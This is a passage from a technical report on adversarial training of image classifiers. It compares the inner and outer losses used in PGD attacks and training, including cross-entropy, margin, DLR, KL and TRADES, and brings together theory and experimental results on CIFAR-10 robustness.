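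The two hybrids also rely more on their second loss than on their first. As Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe it, the initialisation computes one averaged gradient before the main loop begins, so the first loss may determine little more than the first step. That step is large, because APGD starts with a step size of twice the radius, which moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to one edge of its range. But all the remaining steps use the second loss, so it is unsurprising that the hybrid with cross-entropy in the main loop scores close to cross-entropy alone.

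In an earlier study, *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) attacked 25 robust networks with 100 steps of ordinary PGD, starting from the clean image and switching the loss after 50 steps. Cross-entropy followed by the margin beat either loss alone on all 25 networks. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks, it lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better single loss. They tested the reverse order on those 15 networks, where it helped less but still beat both single losses. So the gain comes partly from using two different losses and partly from using cross-entropy first.

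One of their networks, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, shows what the switch adds:

| Use of the 100 steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 52.24 |
| Margin throughout | 52.59 |
| 25% cross-entropy and 75% margin, as a weighted sum | 51.59 |
| 50 steps on each loss, both from the clean image | 50.75 |
| Margin for 50 steps, then cross-entropy | 50.95 |
| Cross-entropy for 50 steps, then margin | 50.29 |

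Running two separate 50-step attacks, one with each loss, and counting a success by either recovers most of the benefit of switching losses during an attack. The two attacks must therefore fail on partly different images. Starting the second attack from the point that cross-entropy has reached gains another half a point. Switching between the margin and DLR gains almost nothing, which Antoniou and colleagues attribute to the similarity of those two losses.

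A margin between probabilities makes a similar transition without a switch. While the network still gives the true class a high probability, this loss raises every wrong class in proportion to its probability, with extra weight on the runner-up. As the runner-up's probability approaches that of the true class, the weights on the remaining classes shrink to zero, and the direction becomes that of the logit margin. Xie and colleagues found this loss stronger than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on all 29 networks they tested, beating the best of the three by 0.03 to 1.56 points. Its vanishing gradient evidently did little harm on these networks, perhaps because adversarial training tends to make predictions less extreme.

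### Networks on which cross-entropy is stronger

The difference between losses varies widely across defences. Using APGD on 43 published defences, Croce and Hein measured a mean robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR. A few defences that mask their gradients account for much of that gap. One CIFAR-10 network scored 89.48% under cross-entropy and 0.49% under DLR. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, cross-entropy found more errors than untargeted DLR, reducing robust accuracy to 44.75% compared with 46.03%.

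Antoniou and colleagues also found mixed results. The margin was the most reliable single loss on average, and on one of the 25 networks it was more than six points stronger than cross-entropy. But on two others it was weaker, by 1.2 points in the worse case. They conclude that nobody can pick the best loss for a network in advance.

Which loss is stronger also depends on the dataset. In the APGD results of Xie and colleagues, the margin is stronger than cross-entropy on all 18 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, by 0.8 to 5.3 points. On ImageNet, cross-entropy is stronger on six of the eleven networks, always by less than half a point. The margin's lead grows from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, but it does not simply increase with the number of classes, since ImageNet has 1,000. The ImageNet results also involve other architectures and a smaller radius of 4/255, so it is hard to say which difference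 is responsible.

### Imbalanced gradients

An attack that tries to maximize the margin (the rival's logit minus the true one) can miss an error, even though the allowed input with the highest margin is guaranteed to be an error if any exists. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) trace some of these failures to the two terms of the loss. When raising the rival's logit and lowering the true one require opposite changes to a pixel, the term with the larger gradient determines the direction of the change, which may be wrong.

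Their toy example has one input value $x$ and two classes. The attack starts at $x = 0$, where the network correctly predicts class 1, and may move up to 2 in either direction. It succeeds only where $z_2 > z_1$. Suppose, for illustration, that at $x = 0$ a move to the right lowers $z_1$ at a rate of 3 and $z_2$ at a rate of 1. The margin $z_2 - z_1$ then rises at a rate of 2, so the attack goes right. But in the example $z_1$ never falls below $z_2$ on that side, and the attack ends at $x = +2$ with the prediction still correct. The error is on the left, where $z_2$ rises above $z_1$. An attack that raised $z_2$ alone would have gone left and found it.

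With two classes, cross-entropy takes the same sign steps as the margin, so it would fail in the same way. The example is more a reason not to rely on any one loss than a reason to prefer cross-entropy.

To measure the effect in a real network, Ma and colleagues take the pixel values where the gradients of the two terms have opposite signs and group them by which gradient is larger in magnitude. They add up the absolute margin gradient in each group and divide the larger total by the smaller. A ratio of 1 means the terms are balanced. Several published defences had far higher ratios than a network with standard adversarial training. On four of them, raising the rival's logit alone was a stronger attack than raising the full margin.

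Their remedy, the margin decomposition attack, has two stages. For the first 20 of 100 steps it follows only one term, either raising the rival's logit or lowering the true one, and it alternates between the two from one restart to the next. For the other 80 steps it follows the full margin. In both stages the steps begin at twice the radius and shrink to zero. These are the results for four of the 17 defences they tested on CIFAR-10, again as robust accuracy in per cent:

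| Defence | PGD on cross-entropy | Margin attack | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32 | 51.49 | 44.70 |
| TRADES | 54.98 | 55.07 | 52.74 |
| Feature scattering | 69.35 | 69.56 | 42.16 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05 | 73.12 | 45.07 |

For the last two defences, cross-entropy and the margin overstate robustness by about the same very large amount, so replacing one with the other would not have revealed the problem. More restarts didn't help much either. On a sample of 1,000 images, the adversarial interpolation network's measured robustness was still 70.7% after 100 restarts of 400 steps each.

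Ma and colleagues suspected label smoothing, which both of these defences use. It replaces the one-hot training label with one that gives some probability to every wrong class. When they added strong smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under margin decomposition went from 44.70% to 44.54%. Smoothing had made the network harder to attack with PGD but no more robust.

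Perhaps margin decomposition works because it changes the loss midway, and the balancing is incidental. Antoniou and colleagues note that their own attack uses only losses with several logit terms, each of which could suffer from imbalance, and yet it was stronger than margin decomposition on 13 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks, by 0.15 points on average. This explanation seems plausible for ordinary robust networks, where the differences are small. But the 15 networks include none of the six defences that Ma and colleagues had singled out as imbalanced, so the comparison provides little evidence about gaps of 25 points or more.

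### Why a stronger attack may not make better training data

All of these measurements were made on fixed networks. Training differs in several ways, most obviously in the length of the attack. The evaluations above mostly use 100 steps, while training typically runs one attack of about ten steps per image. A hybrid that needs 50 steps to benefit from each loss may help little when the attack has only ten.

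An evaluation also counts any error the attack finds, however slight, whereas training needs a perturbed image that is useful for updating the weights, and how useful it is depends partly on the outer loss. Of the two points from the beginning of the section, the one with logits $(2, 2.1, 0)$ is an error and the one with $(2, 1.9, 1.9)$ is not, so only the first counts in an evaluation. But the second has the higher cross-entropy, so if that is the outer loss, it is not obvious which point is more useful for training.

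Experiments that vary the strength of the training attack without changing the loss give some idea of what to expect from a loss that finds more errors. Up to a point, stronger attacks improve robustness. Gowal and colleagues gained 2.59 points of robust accuracy by going from 4 attack steps to 8, another 0.75 from 8 to 10, and 0.51 from 10 to 16. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) varied the number of steps and the radius while training a small network to imitate a robust teacher, and stronger attacks went with higher accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), cutting the attack from 30 steps to 5 did little harm under the better training recipes, but it left two recipes that mix in clean images with almost no robustness.

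Other results contradict this or show no real difference. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) compared training on two large steps with training on seven small ones, and the networks reached 46.2% and 47.2% accuracy, respectively, under 100-step PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) argues that rough approximations to the inner maximum are enough for training, even though evaluation requires strong attacks. Stronger attacks in training can also reduce clean accuracy. When *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) raised the radius to 10/255 partway through training, one method gained 0.4 points under AutoAttack but lost 3.2 points on clean images.

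Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, train on perturbed images that the network confidently misclassifies, but choose those with the lowest loss instead of the highest. They find these images by stopping PGD early, and report robustness without the usual drop in clean accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) describes a setting, with few training samples and attacks aimed directly at the informative part of the input, in which weaker training attacks give better robustness. These studies change the number of steps, the radius or the stopping point, so they bear only indirectly on the choice of loss, but they cast doubt on the idea that training with a stronger attack is always better.

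The most serious problem with the inference is that the network adapts during training. When a margin attack finds two points more errors than cross-entropy in a frozen network, it is exploiting weaknesses left by that network's own training. A network trained on margin adversaries from the start would have different weaknesses, and the margin attack might find no more errors in it than cross-entropy does. The network can also reduce its training loss by making its gradients less useful to the attack, as often happens when the attack takes too few steps. The label smoothing experiment shows how a change in training can stop PGD from finding errors without removing them. If training on the margin led a network to unbalance the two terms of that loss, the attack would weaken during training, however strong it had been against the frozen network.

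## Pairing the inner loss with the outer loss

The attack determines which perturbed image the network trains on, and the outer loss determines what the network learns from it, so an inner loss may suit one outer loss better than another. One theoretical argument is for using the same loss in both places, and an opposing one is for attacking the margin whatever loss the network minimises.

### The two outer losses and their six pairs

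As before, $p$ is the network's prediction on the clean image and $p'$ its prediction on the perturbed one. For a single image, the two outer losses are

$$L_{\mathrm{AT}} = -\log p'_y, \qquad L_{\mathrm{TRADES}} = -\log p_y + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p').$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much TRADES cares about stability compared with clean accuracy. Robey and colleagues use 5 in their TRADES baseline.

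TRADES has two terms because Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts, the clean error and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the network gets right but that an allowed perturbation can push across a decision boundary. Lowering one part can raise the other. In their toy example, the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label flips every $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has no clean error but a robust error of 100%, while one that always gives the same answer has a clean error of 50% and a robust error of 50%.

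Some papers, such as *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2023), use the cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial predictions as the second TRADES term. This adds the entropy of the clean prediction to the KL divergence. The attack stays the same, but the weight update also encourages confident clean predictions.

Combining the two outer losses with three inner losses gives six pairs: AT-CE (CE is cross-entropy), AT-margin, AT-KL, TRADES-CE, TRADES-margin and TRADES-KL. In AT-CE and TRADES-KL, the attack raises exactly the part of the outer loss that depends on the perturbation. The other four pairs are mismatched. In TRADES-margin, for example, the attack uses the label to search for a perturbation that causes a wrong prediction, but the KL term in the outer loss then pulls the perturbed prediction towards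 the clean prediction, even if the clean prediction is wrong.

The textbook versions of adversarial training use matched pairs. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) still defines it with one loss for both generating the attack and training the weights, and Awasthi, Mao and colleagues credited TRADES with the best results in several tasks as of 2023. Neither statement shows which pair of losses was used to train the most robust models of 2025 and 2026.

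### The case for using one loss twice

The argument for a matched pair rests on Danskin's theorem, which concerns the slope of a maximum. Let $F(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, \delta)$ be the worst-case loss on one image. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, states the conditions: $S$ is closed and bounded, $L$ is continuous, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ exists and is continuous. The rate at which $F$ changes when the weights move in a direction $\gamma$ is then

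$$D_\gamma F(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} \langle \gamma, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta) \rangle,$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, $\delta^*$, then $\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, \delta^*)$. In other words, training can freeze the perturbation and differentiate as if it were constant. A change in the weights also moves the best perturbation, but at a maximum that movement has no first-order effect on the loss.

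This conclusion can fail when several perturbations maximise the loss. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. If the attack returns the first perturbation, the weight step is $-t(1, 2)$. This lowers the loss at the first perturbation by $5t$ but raises it at the second by $3t$, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step of $-t(1, 0)$ would have lowered the loss at both perturbations.

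Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample of this kind to a corollary by Mądry and colleagues, which concluded that the gradient at any inner maximiser gives a descent direction. A smaller learning rate does not fix the problem. Assuming convexity would not make the corollary true either. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states the convex version of the theorem, in which the gradient at a maximiser is a subgradient of the worst-case loss, but a step against a subgradient can still increase that loss, as in the example above.

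Ties or near-ties seem to be common in practice. Cevher shows that attacks on the same image from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with very similar losses.

Latorre and colleagues propose a remedy called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples for each update and looks for the steepest direction that accounts for all of them. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as finding the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the two-weight example, equal weights give $(1, 0)$, the gradient that lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training. But ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, which include most networks in use, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory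 cannot explain why. So breaking the theorem's conditions evidently does little harm by itself.

An inexact attack also violates the theorem's conditions. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version for non-smooth networks that still needs at least one exact maximiser, and describes a case in which a suboptimal point gives a zero gradient, so training stalls. Because PGD is inexact, the theorem does not strictly apply even to AT-CE when it uses PGD.

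What a mismatched pair loses follows from the chain rule. Let $\delta^*(\theta)$ maximise the margin while the network minimises cross-entropy $\ell$. The full derivative is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,\ell(\theta, \delta^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta}\,\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}.$$

Training uses only the first term. The second term is zero in a matched pair with a single, smoothly moving maximiser, but generally not in a mismatched pair, because the cross-entropy may still be rising or falling where the margin peaks. However, a pixel value that the attack has pushed firmly against the edge of its allowed range stays there after a small change in the weights, so it contributes nothing to the second term. Sign steps tend to push pixel values to the edge, so the second term may well be small. Nobody seems to have measured it in the work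 discussed here.

### The case for attacking the margin

Robey and colleagues start from the goal of training instead of the gradient. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The aim is a low worst-case classification error, so both players should be judged by the 0-1 loss. The attacker tries to cause an error, and the defender tries to have few errors at the points that the attacker finds.
2. The defender can safely minimise an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, such as cross-entropy.
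3. The attacker can't safely maximise one, because the maximiser may cause no error even if another allowed perturbation would.
4. The attacker doesn't need a bound anyway, since maximising the margin over all wrong classes finds an error whenever one exists.
5. The attacker should therefore maximise the margin while the defender minimises cross-entropy.

A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is the other's loss. The proposal is called "non-zero-sum" because the attacker and defender have different objectives. In this report's terms, it is AT-margin with a separate attack on each wrong class.

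The example behind step 3 is stated for a general number of classes. With ten classes and an offset of 0.01, suppose an attack can reach only two points. At point A, the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. At point B, the true class has 0.49, one wrong class has 0.51 and the other eight have almost zero.

| Point | True class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | Error? |
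|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | -0.10 | No |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.04 | Yes |

Cross-entropy prefers A by a wide margin, so the attack misses the error at B. The logit margin prefers B.

I think this argument about attacks is sound, but it applies less widely than it first appears. Robey and colleagues write that the upper bound can be arbitrarily large while the network is still right. That requires an unlimited number of classes. With ten, a correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least 0.1, so its cross-entropy is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A wrong prediction gives the true class at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. An exact cross-entropy attack can therefore miss an existing error only if the highest loss it finds lies between those two values, since a higher loss is itself an error and a lower maximum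 means no error exists. With two classes, both limits equal $\ln 2$, so an exact attack cannot miss an error in this way.

The classifier with two input values from the last section fits this pattern. Its logits are $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$, the input is $(0, -1)$, the true class is class 1, and the perturbation may have a Euclidean length of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is highest, at 0.97, for the perturbation $(0, 0.8)$, which gives logits $(0.2, 0, 0)$ and a correct prediction. The margin loss is highest at about $(0.57, 0.57)$, which gives logits $(0.43, -0.57, 0.57)$ and a wrong prediction, although cross-entropy is slightly lower there, at 0.92. This example doesn't carry over to the usual $\ell_\infty$ setting, though others might exist. If each input value could move by 0.8 independently, cross-entropy would peak at a corner with logits $(0.2, -0.8, 0.8)$, where the prediction is also wrong.

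### Does the usual method lose every guarantee?

Robey and colleagues go further and claim that using a surrogate loss for both players "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The derivation below, which is not from their paper, suggests that this claim is too strong.

Cross-entropy in bits is $b(\delta) = -\log_2 p'_y$. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the network is wrong, because $p'_y \le 1/2$ there. So $b$ is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every perturbation, and its maximum is at least as large as the worst-case 0-1 loss. If the worst-case cross-entropy averages 0.3 bits over some images, the robust error on those images is at most 30%. With natural logarithms, one has to divide the loss by $\ln 2$ first, since the loss of 0.71 at point B is below 1 even though the network is wrong there.

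Now let $\delta_M$ be an exact maximiser of the margin. It is an error if any error exists, so

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \mathbf{1}[\text{error at } \delta] \;\le\; b(\delta_M) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} b(\delta).$$

Both pairs therefore give a valid upper bound, and the AT-margin bound is at least as tight as the AT-CE bound. In the ten-class example, the worst-case error is 1, the AT-margin bound is 1.03 bits and the AT-CE bound is 3.18 bits.

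Neither bound is very useful at current levels of robustness. If half the images are misclassified with an average loss of two bits, which corresponds to a true-class probability of about 0.25, those images alone bring the average loss over all images to 1 bit, and the bound allows a robust error of 100%. A bound on training images also applies only to those images, so it can't rule out robust overfitting.

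A tighter bound also doesn't necessarily give a more useful weight update. At point A, the cross-entropy gradient has a weight of $-0.89$ on the true logit and about 0.1 on each of the others, so the update raises the true logit relative to all nine others. At point B, the weights are $-0.51$ on the true logit and $0.51$ on the largest other logit, so the update affects almost only those two classes. The inequality doesn't determine which update improves the network more.

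A looser bound of the same kind holds for TRADES. If an error is reachable, either the clean probability of the true class is low, which makes the first term large, or the prediction must change a lot to become an error, which makes the KL term large. For $\beta = 1$, minimising over the clean probability gives a loss of at least 0.41 on such an image, in natural logarithms, so the robust error is at most about 2.4 times the average loss. The argument needs only a perturbation with $p'_y \le 1/2$. Exact maximisers of cross-entropy and of the margin both satisfy this when an error exists, so the bound holds for all three TRADES pairs.

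With AT-KL, the training loss can be lower than the worst-case error. Take two classes and a clean prediction of $(0.51, 0.49)$, with the true class listed first. Suppose the attack can reach either $(0.49, 0.51)$, which is an error with a KL divergence of 0.0008 nats, or $(0.70, 0.30)$, which is correct with a divergence of 0.079 nats. The KL attack chooses the second because its divergence is larger. The cross-entropy used for training is then 0.51 bits, although the worst-case error on this image is 1.

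For more than two classes and an exact search, the six pairs compare as follows:

| Pair | Danskin's theorem applies, given a single maximiser | Attack finds an error whenever one exists | Outer loss bounds robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-CE | Yes | No | Yes |
| AT-margin | No | Yes | Yes, at least as tightly as AT-CE |
| AT-KL | No | No | No |
| TRADES-CE | No | No | Yes, after scaling |
| TRADES-margin | No | Yes | Yes, after scaling |
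| TRADES-KL | Yes | No | Yes, after scaling |

The original theory of TRADES concerns a slightly different attack. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues use a single score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the prediction, and their attack maximises $\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$, where $\phi$ is a decreasing loss, $x'$ is the perturbed image and $\lambda$ controls the trade-off. This always pushes the score away from the class the network predicts on the clean image, so it is a margin attack with the predicted label in place of the true one. Awasthi and colleagues call the multi-class version a heuristic extension. The KL divergence can also rise when the network becomes more confident in its clean prediction, so TRADES-margin may be closer to the theory than TRADES-KL in this respect.

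### What an inexact search changes

The last two columns of the table assume an exact search. With any inner loss, however, PGD can stop at a correctly classified point with a true-class probability of 0.9 while an error exists elsewhere. The outer loss for AT is then 0.15 bits, although the worst-case error is 1.

An inexact margin attack can even miss an error that a cross-entropy attack finds. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora show that aiming at the runner-up class can fail, using a linear classifier with logits $(2x_1, x_1, 10x_2)$ and the input $(1, 0)$. The clean logits are $(2, 1, 0)$, and class 1 is correct. Class 2 is the runner-up but can't overtake class 1 within a radius of 0.3, while class 3 can, since raising $x_2$ to 0.3 gives it a logit of 3.

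At the clean input, the gradient of the margin involves only classes 1 and 2, so the attack lowers $x_1$, leaves $x_2$ unchanged and never finds the error. Cross-entropy gives class 3 a weight of 0.09, and class 3's logit rises by 10 per unit of $x_2$, so the attack raises $x_2$ and succeeds. With a random start, the margin attack would sometimes succeed, if the start lifted class 3's logit above class 2's.

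This is why Robey and colleagues run a separate attack for each wrong class and keep the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 that means nine attacks per image instead of one. Their theoretical result doesn't cover the faster version of AT-margin, which runs PGD once on the untargeted margin, and it covers the nine-attack version only if each attack finds its maximum.

### The reflected loss

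Mianjy and Arora reach a similar recommendation by another route, and they do prove something about the search. They consider two classes, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single score $f(x)$, so that $u = y f(x)$ is positive when the network is right. Cross-entropy is $\ell(u) = \log(1 + e^{-u})$. They keep it for the weight update but attack its reflection about the origin,

$$\ell_-(u) = -\ell(-u) = -\log(1 + e^{u}),$$

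which lies below the 0-1 loss instead of above it. The attack then raises the log-probability of the wrong class instead of lowering that of the right one.

With two classes, both losses rise as $u$ falls. They therefore have the same maximisers and the same gradient signs, and a sign-step attack takes the same steps with either. Their gradients differ in size. At $u = 10$, where the network is confidently right, the slope of cross-entropy is about $-0.00005$ and that of the reflected loss is almost exactly $-1$, so an attack whose steps scale with the gradient hardly moves under cross-entropy.

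The experiments fit this. For a network trained without attacks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the error rate under FGSM was 23.6% with either loss. Under PGD with the $\ell_2$ norm, it was 0.3% with cross-entropy and 25.6% with the reflected loss.

For the reflected loss, Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD gets close to the best attack in a limited number of steps, provided that some attack causes an error by a sufficient margin. They also prove that training as a whole reaches a low robust error. The proof covers two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, a fixed top layer and $\ell_2$-bounded perturbations, and it assumes that a linear classifier can separate the data by more than the attack radius. They acknowledge that such data doesn't require a neural network. The result is useful as a first complete analysis of both loops, but its setting is much simpler than CIFAR-10.

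Mianjy and Arora tested an extension to CIFAR-10, in which the attack raises the log-probability of whichever wrong class is currently the most likely. This is similar to the margin attack but not identical. They trained for 20 epochs at a radius of 8/255, with 2, 4, 16 or 32 attack steps. At every step count, robust accuracy under 50-step PGD was within 0.13 points of that from training with the cross-entropy attack. With 16 steps, it was 48.79%, against 48.92% for cross-entropy. They also note that training on handwritten digits with their weaker cross-entropy attacks still produced competitive networks, and suggest that adversarial training may not need a strong attack.

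### Calibration and consistency

An upper bound guarantees little unless lowering it eventually leads to the lowest achievable error. In ordinary classification, cross-entropy has this property, which theorists call consistency. Calibration, a related condition, requires that at each input, any prediction that nearly minimises the expected surrogate loss also nearly minimises the expected error.

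Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, prove that worst-case convex losses, including worst-case cross-entropy, are not calibrated for two-class problems. Their result covers any family of classifiers, such as small ReLU networks, that includes the zero function and can assign either class to the whole ball of allowed perturbations around each input.

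An input whose label is equally likely to be either class shows why. A constant score of 1 has an expected cross-entropy of 1.17 bits, while a score of 0 has exactly 1 bit. But the constant score is right half the time whatever the attack does, whereas an attack can push a score near 0 to the wrong side whichever label is correct. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favors scores near 0, even though their worst-case error is 100% instead of 50%.

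A ramp loss avoids this. It equals 1 for wrong answers, falls linearly to 0 as $u$ rises to some $\rho$, and stays at 0 from there. The score of 0 then has a loss of 1 and a constant score of at least $\rho$ has a loss of 0.5, so the robust answer has the lower ramp loss. Awasthi and colleagues prove that the worst-case version of the ramp loss is calibrated for one-layer ReLU networks under certain conditions. Calibration isn't enough for consistency, though, since they also show that no continuous surrogate of the usual form is consistent for linear classifiers on every data distribution.

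The 50/50 input may also matter for clearly labelled photographs, because a related failure occurs without that kind of label noise. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023) construct a two-class problem that some linear classifier solves with zero robust error, but on which TRADES is inconsistent for every value of its trade-off parameter. Their alternative loss, which is consistent on that problem, beat TRADES by 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The gain is fairly small and comes from changing the whole objective.

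*On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) disputes the practical conclusion that one should avoid convex losses. It shows that they are not a problem if one chooses the decision threshold appropriately instead of fixing it at zero.

None of this favours the margin over cross-entropy as an inner loss. With two classes, an exact attack on either loss finds the same worst-case perturbation, so AT-CE and AT-margin minimise the same function and the calibration result applies equally to both. The two pairs can differ only when there are three or more classes or the search is inexact. Both conditions hold in CIFAR-10 training, and the theory does not predict which pair produces the more robust network there.

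## What happened when only the inner loss was changed

Choosing among the six pairs of outer and inner losses requires experiment, because theory does not determine which is best. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with every combination of two outer losses and three inner losses under the same settings, then tested each network with a weaker and a stronger attack. Under both outer losses, the networks trained on margin adversaries scored highest against the weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, they scored 1.2 to 3.2 points lower than the networks trained on cross-entropy adversaries.

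### The design

All the networks are WideResNet-28-10s, trained with ten PGD steps at the standard radius of 8/255. All six pairs also use the same optimiser, weight decay and learning-rate schedule.

The comparison covers two data settings. In the first, the networks train only on CIFAR-10, in batches of 128, for about 78,000 weight updates. In the second, half of each batch comes from 500,000 extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, which a separate classifier, trained without attacks, labelled. The second setting also uses batches of 1,024 and 19,500 weight updates, so the two differ in more than the amount of data.

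Because adversarial training is noisy, Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each pair. During training, they measured robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images, and kept each network's weights from the point where this accuracy was highest. They ran the final tests only on the network with the higher held-out accuracy.

The weaker final test is 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss. The stronger test runs three attacks in sequence:

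- AutoAttack's version of PGD on cross-entropy, with 100 steps from each of five starting points;
- the same attack on the DLR loss, again with 100 steps from five starting points;
- MultiTargeted, which raises the margin of one chosen wrong class at a time, with 200 steps from each of ten starting points.

As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, which takes up to 3,000 gradient steps per image instead of 40. On two published networks, the combined attacks gave robust accuracies within 0.06 points of those on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

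### The results

These are the accuracies in per cent for training on CIFAR-10 alone. The last column subtracts the stronger test from the weaker one.

| Pair | Clean | Weaker test | Stronger test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-CE | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 3.07 |
| AT-KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 2.14 |
| AT-margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 5.93 |
| TRADES-CE | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 1.43 |
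| TRADES-KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 1.94 |
| TRADES-margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 3.19 |

With the 500,000 extra images, every pair becomes more accurate and more robust:

| Pair | Clean | Weaker test | Stronger test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT-CE | 90.93 | 61.46 | 58.41 | 3.05 |
| AT-KL | 91.86 | 59.49 | 56.89 | 2.60 |
| AT-margin | 90.01 | 61.53 | 55.18 | 6.35 |
| TRADES-CE | 89.12 | 61.25 | 58.98 | 2.27 |
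| TRADES-KL | 88.36 | 61.11 | 59.45 | 1.66 |
| TRADES-margin | 86.88 | 61.37 | 57.82 | 3.55 |

Under AT on CIFAR-10 alone, replacing cross-entropy in the attack lowers accuracy in the stronger test from 50.80% to 48.79% with the margin and to 48.53% with KL. Drops of about two points are large in this field. Gowal and colleagues gained about as much, 2.1 points, when they kept AT-CE and moved to a WideResNet-34-20, which has about five times as many parameters.

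Under TRADES, cross-entropy again gives the highest robust accuracy, at 52.76%, followed by KL at 51.91% and the margin at 51.28%. All three are above the best AT pair. Standard TRADES uses the KL attack, but TRADES-CE is more robust here and no less accurate on clean images. With the extra data, TRADES-KL has higher robust accuracy than TRADES-CE (59.45% versus 58.98%), but its clean accuracy is 0.76 points lower.

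The effect of using a KL attack depends heavily on the outer loss. On CIFAR-10 alone, KL scores 2.27 points lower than cross-entropy under AT and 0.85 lower under TRADES. With extra data, it scores 1.52 points lower under AT but 0.47 higher under TRADES. AT-KL was the only pair in the theoretical comparison whose training loss gave no bound on the robust error, so KL's worse results under AT are not surprising. The margin scores lower than cross-entropy under both outer losses and in both data settings.

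Gowal and colleagues returned to TRADES with its usual KL attack for the record-setting networks at the end of their study, even when training without extra data. Those networks also used a different activation function, larger batches and weights averaged over training. The study includes no TRADES-CE version of this setup, so it is unclear whether the 0.85-point advantage would have carried over.

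### The ranking reverses in the stronger test

When trained on CIFAR-10 alone, AT-margin scores highest of the six pairs in the weaker test, at 54.72%, but second to last in the stronger test, 0.26 points above AT-KL. With extra data, it again scores highest in the weaker test, at 61.53%, but last in the stronger one.

AT-margin's drop of 5.93 points means the stronger test finds errors on 593 more of the 10,000 test images than the weaker test. For AT-CE the figure is 307. Some drop is normal because the stronger test is a better search, but AT-margin loses about twice as much as AT-CE in both data settings. The drop is smaller for TRADES-margin, at 3.19 points, or 3.55 with extra data, but it is still the largest of the three TRADES pairs.

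The weaker test also barely separates the five pairs other than AT-KL. They lie within 0.9 points of each other on CIFAR-10 alone and within about 0.4 points with extra data, compared with 4.0 and 4.3 points in the stronger test. Mianjy and Arora used 50-step PGD to measure their near-tie between cross-entropy and a margin-like attack, so they could easily have missed a gap like this one.

### Which gaps are larger than the noise

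Networks trained with the same settings but different random seeds get slightly different scores. To measure this variation, Gowal and colleagues trained AT-CE ten times in each data setting. Its robust accuracy was 50.80 ± 0.23% on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.41 ± 0.25% with extra data. These figures are also the AT-CE entries in the tables. Each of the other entries is the score of the better of two networks.

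If the ± figures are standard deviations and the other pairs vary about as much as AT-CE, the difference between two single networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.23 \approx 0.33$ points. For the difference between a single network and AT-CE's ten-run average, it is about 0.24 points. As a rough rule, gaps of less than 0.65 points between two single networks, or less than 0.5 points from the AT-CE average, could easily be due to chance. These limits are slightly higher with extra data.

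| Gap in the stronger test (points) | CIFAR-10 alone | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| AT-CE minus AT-KL | 2.27 | 1.52 |
| AT-CE minus AT-margin | 2.01 | 3.23 |
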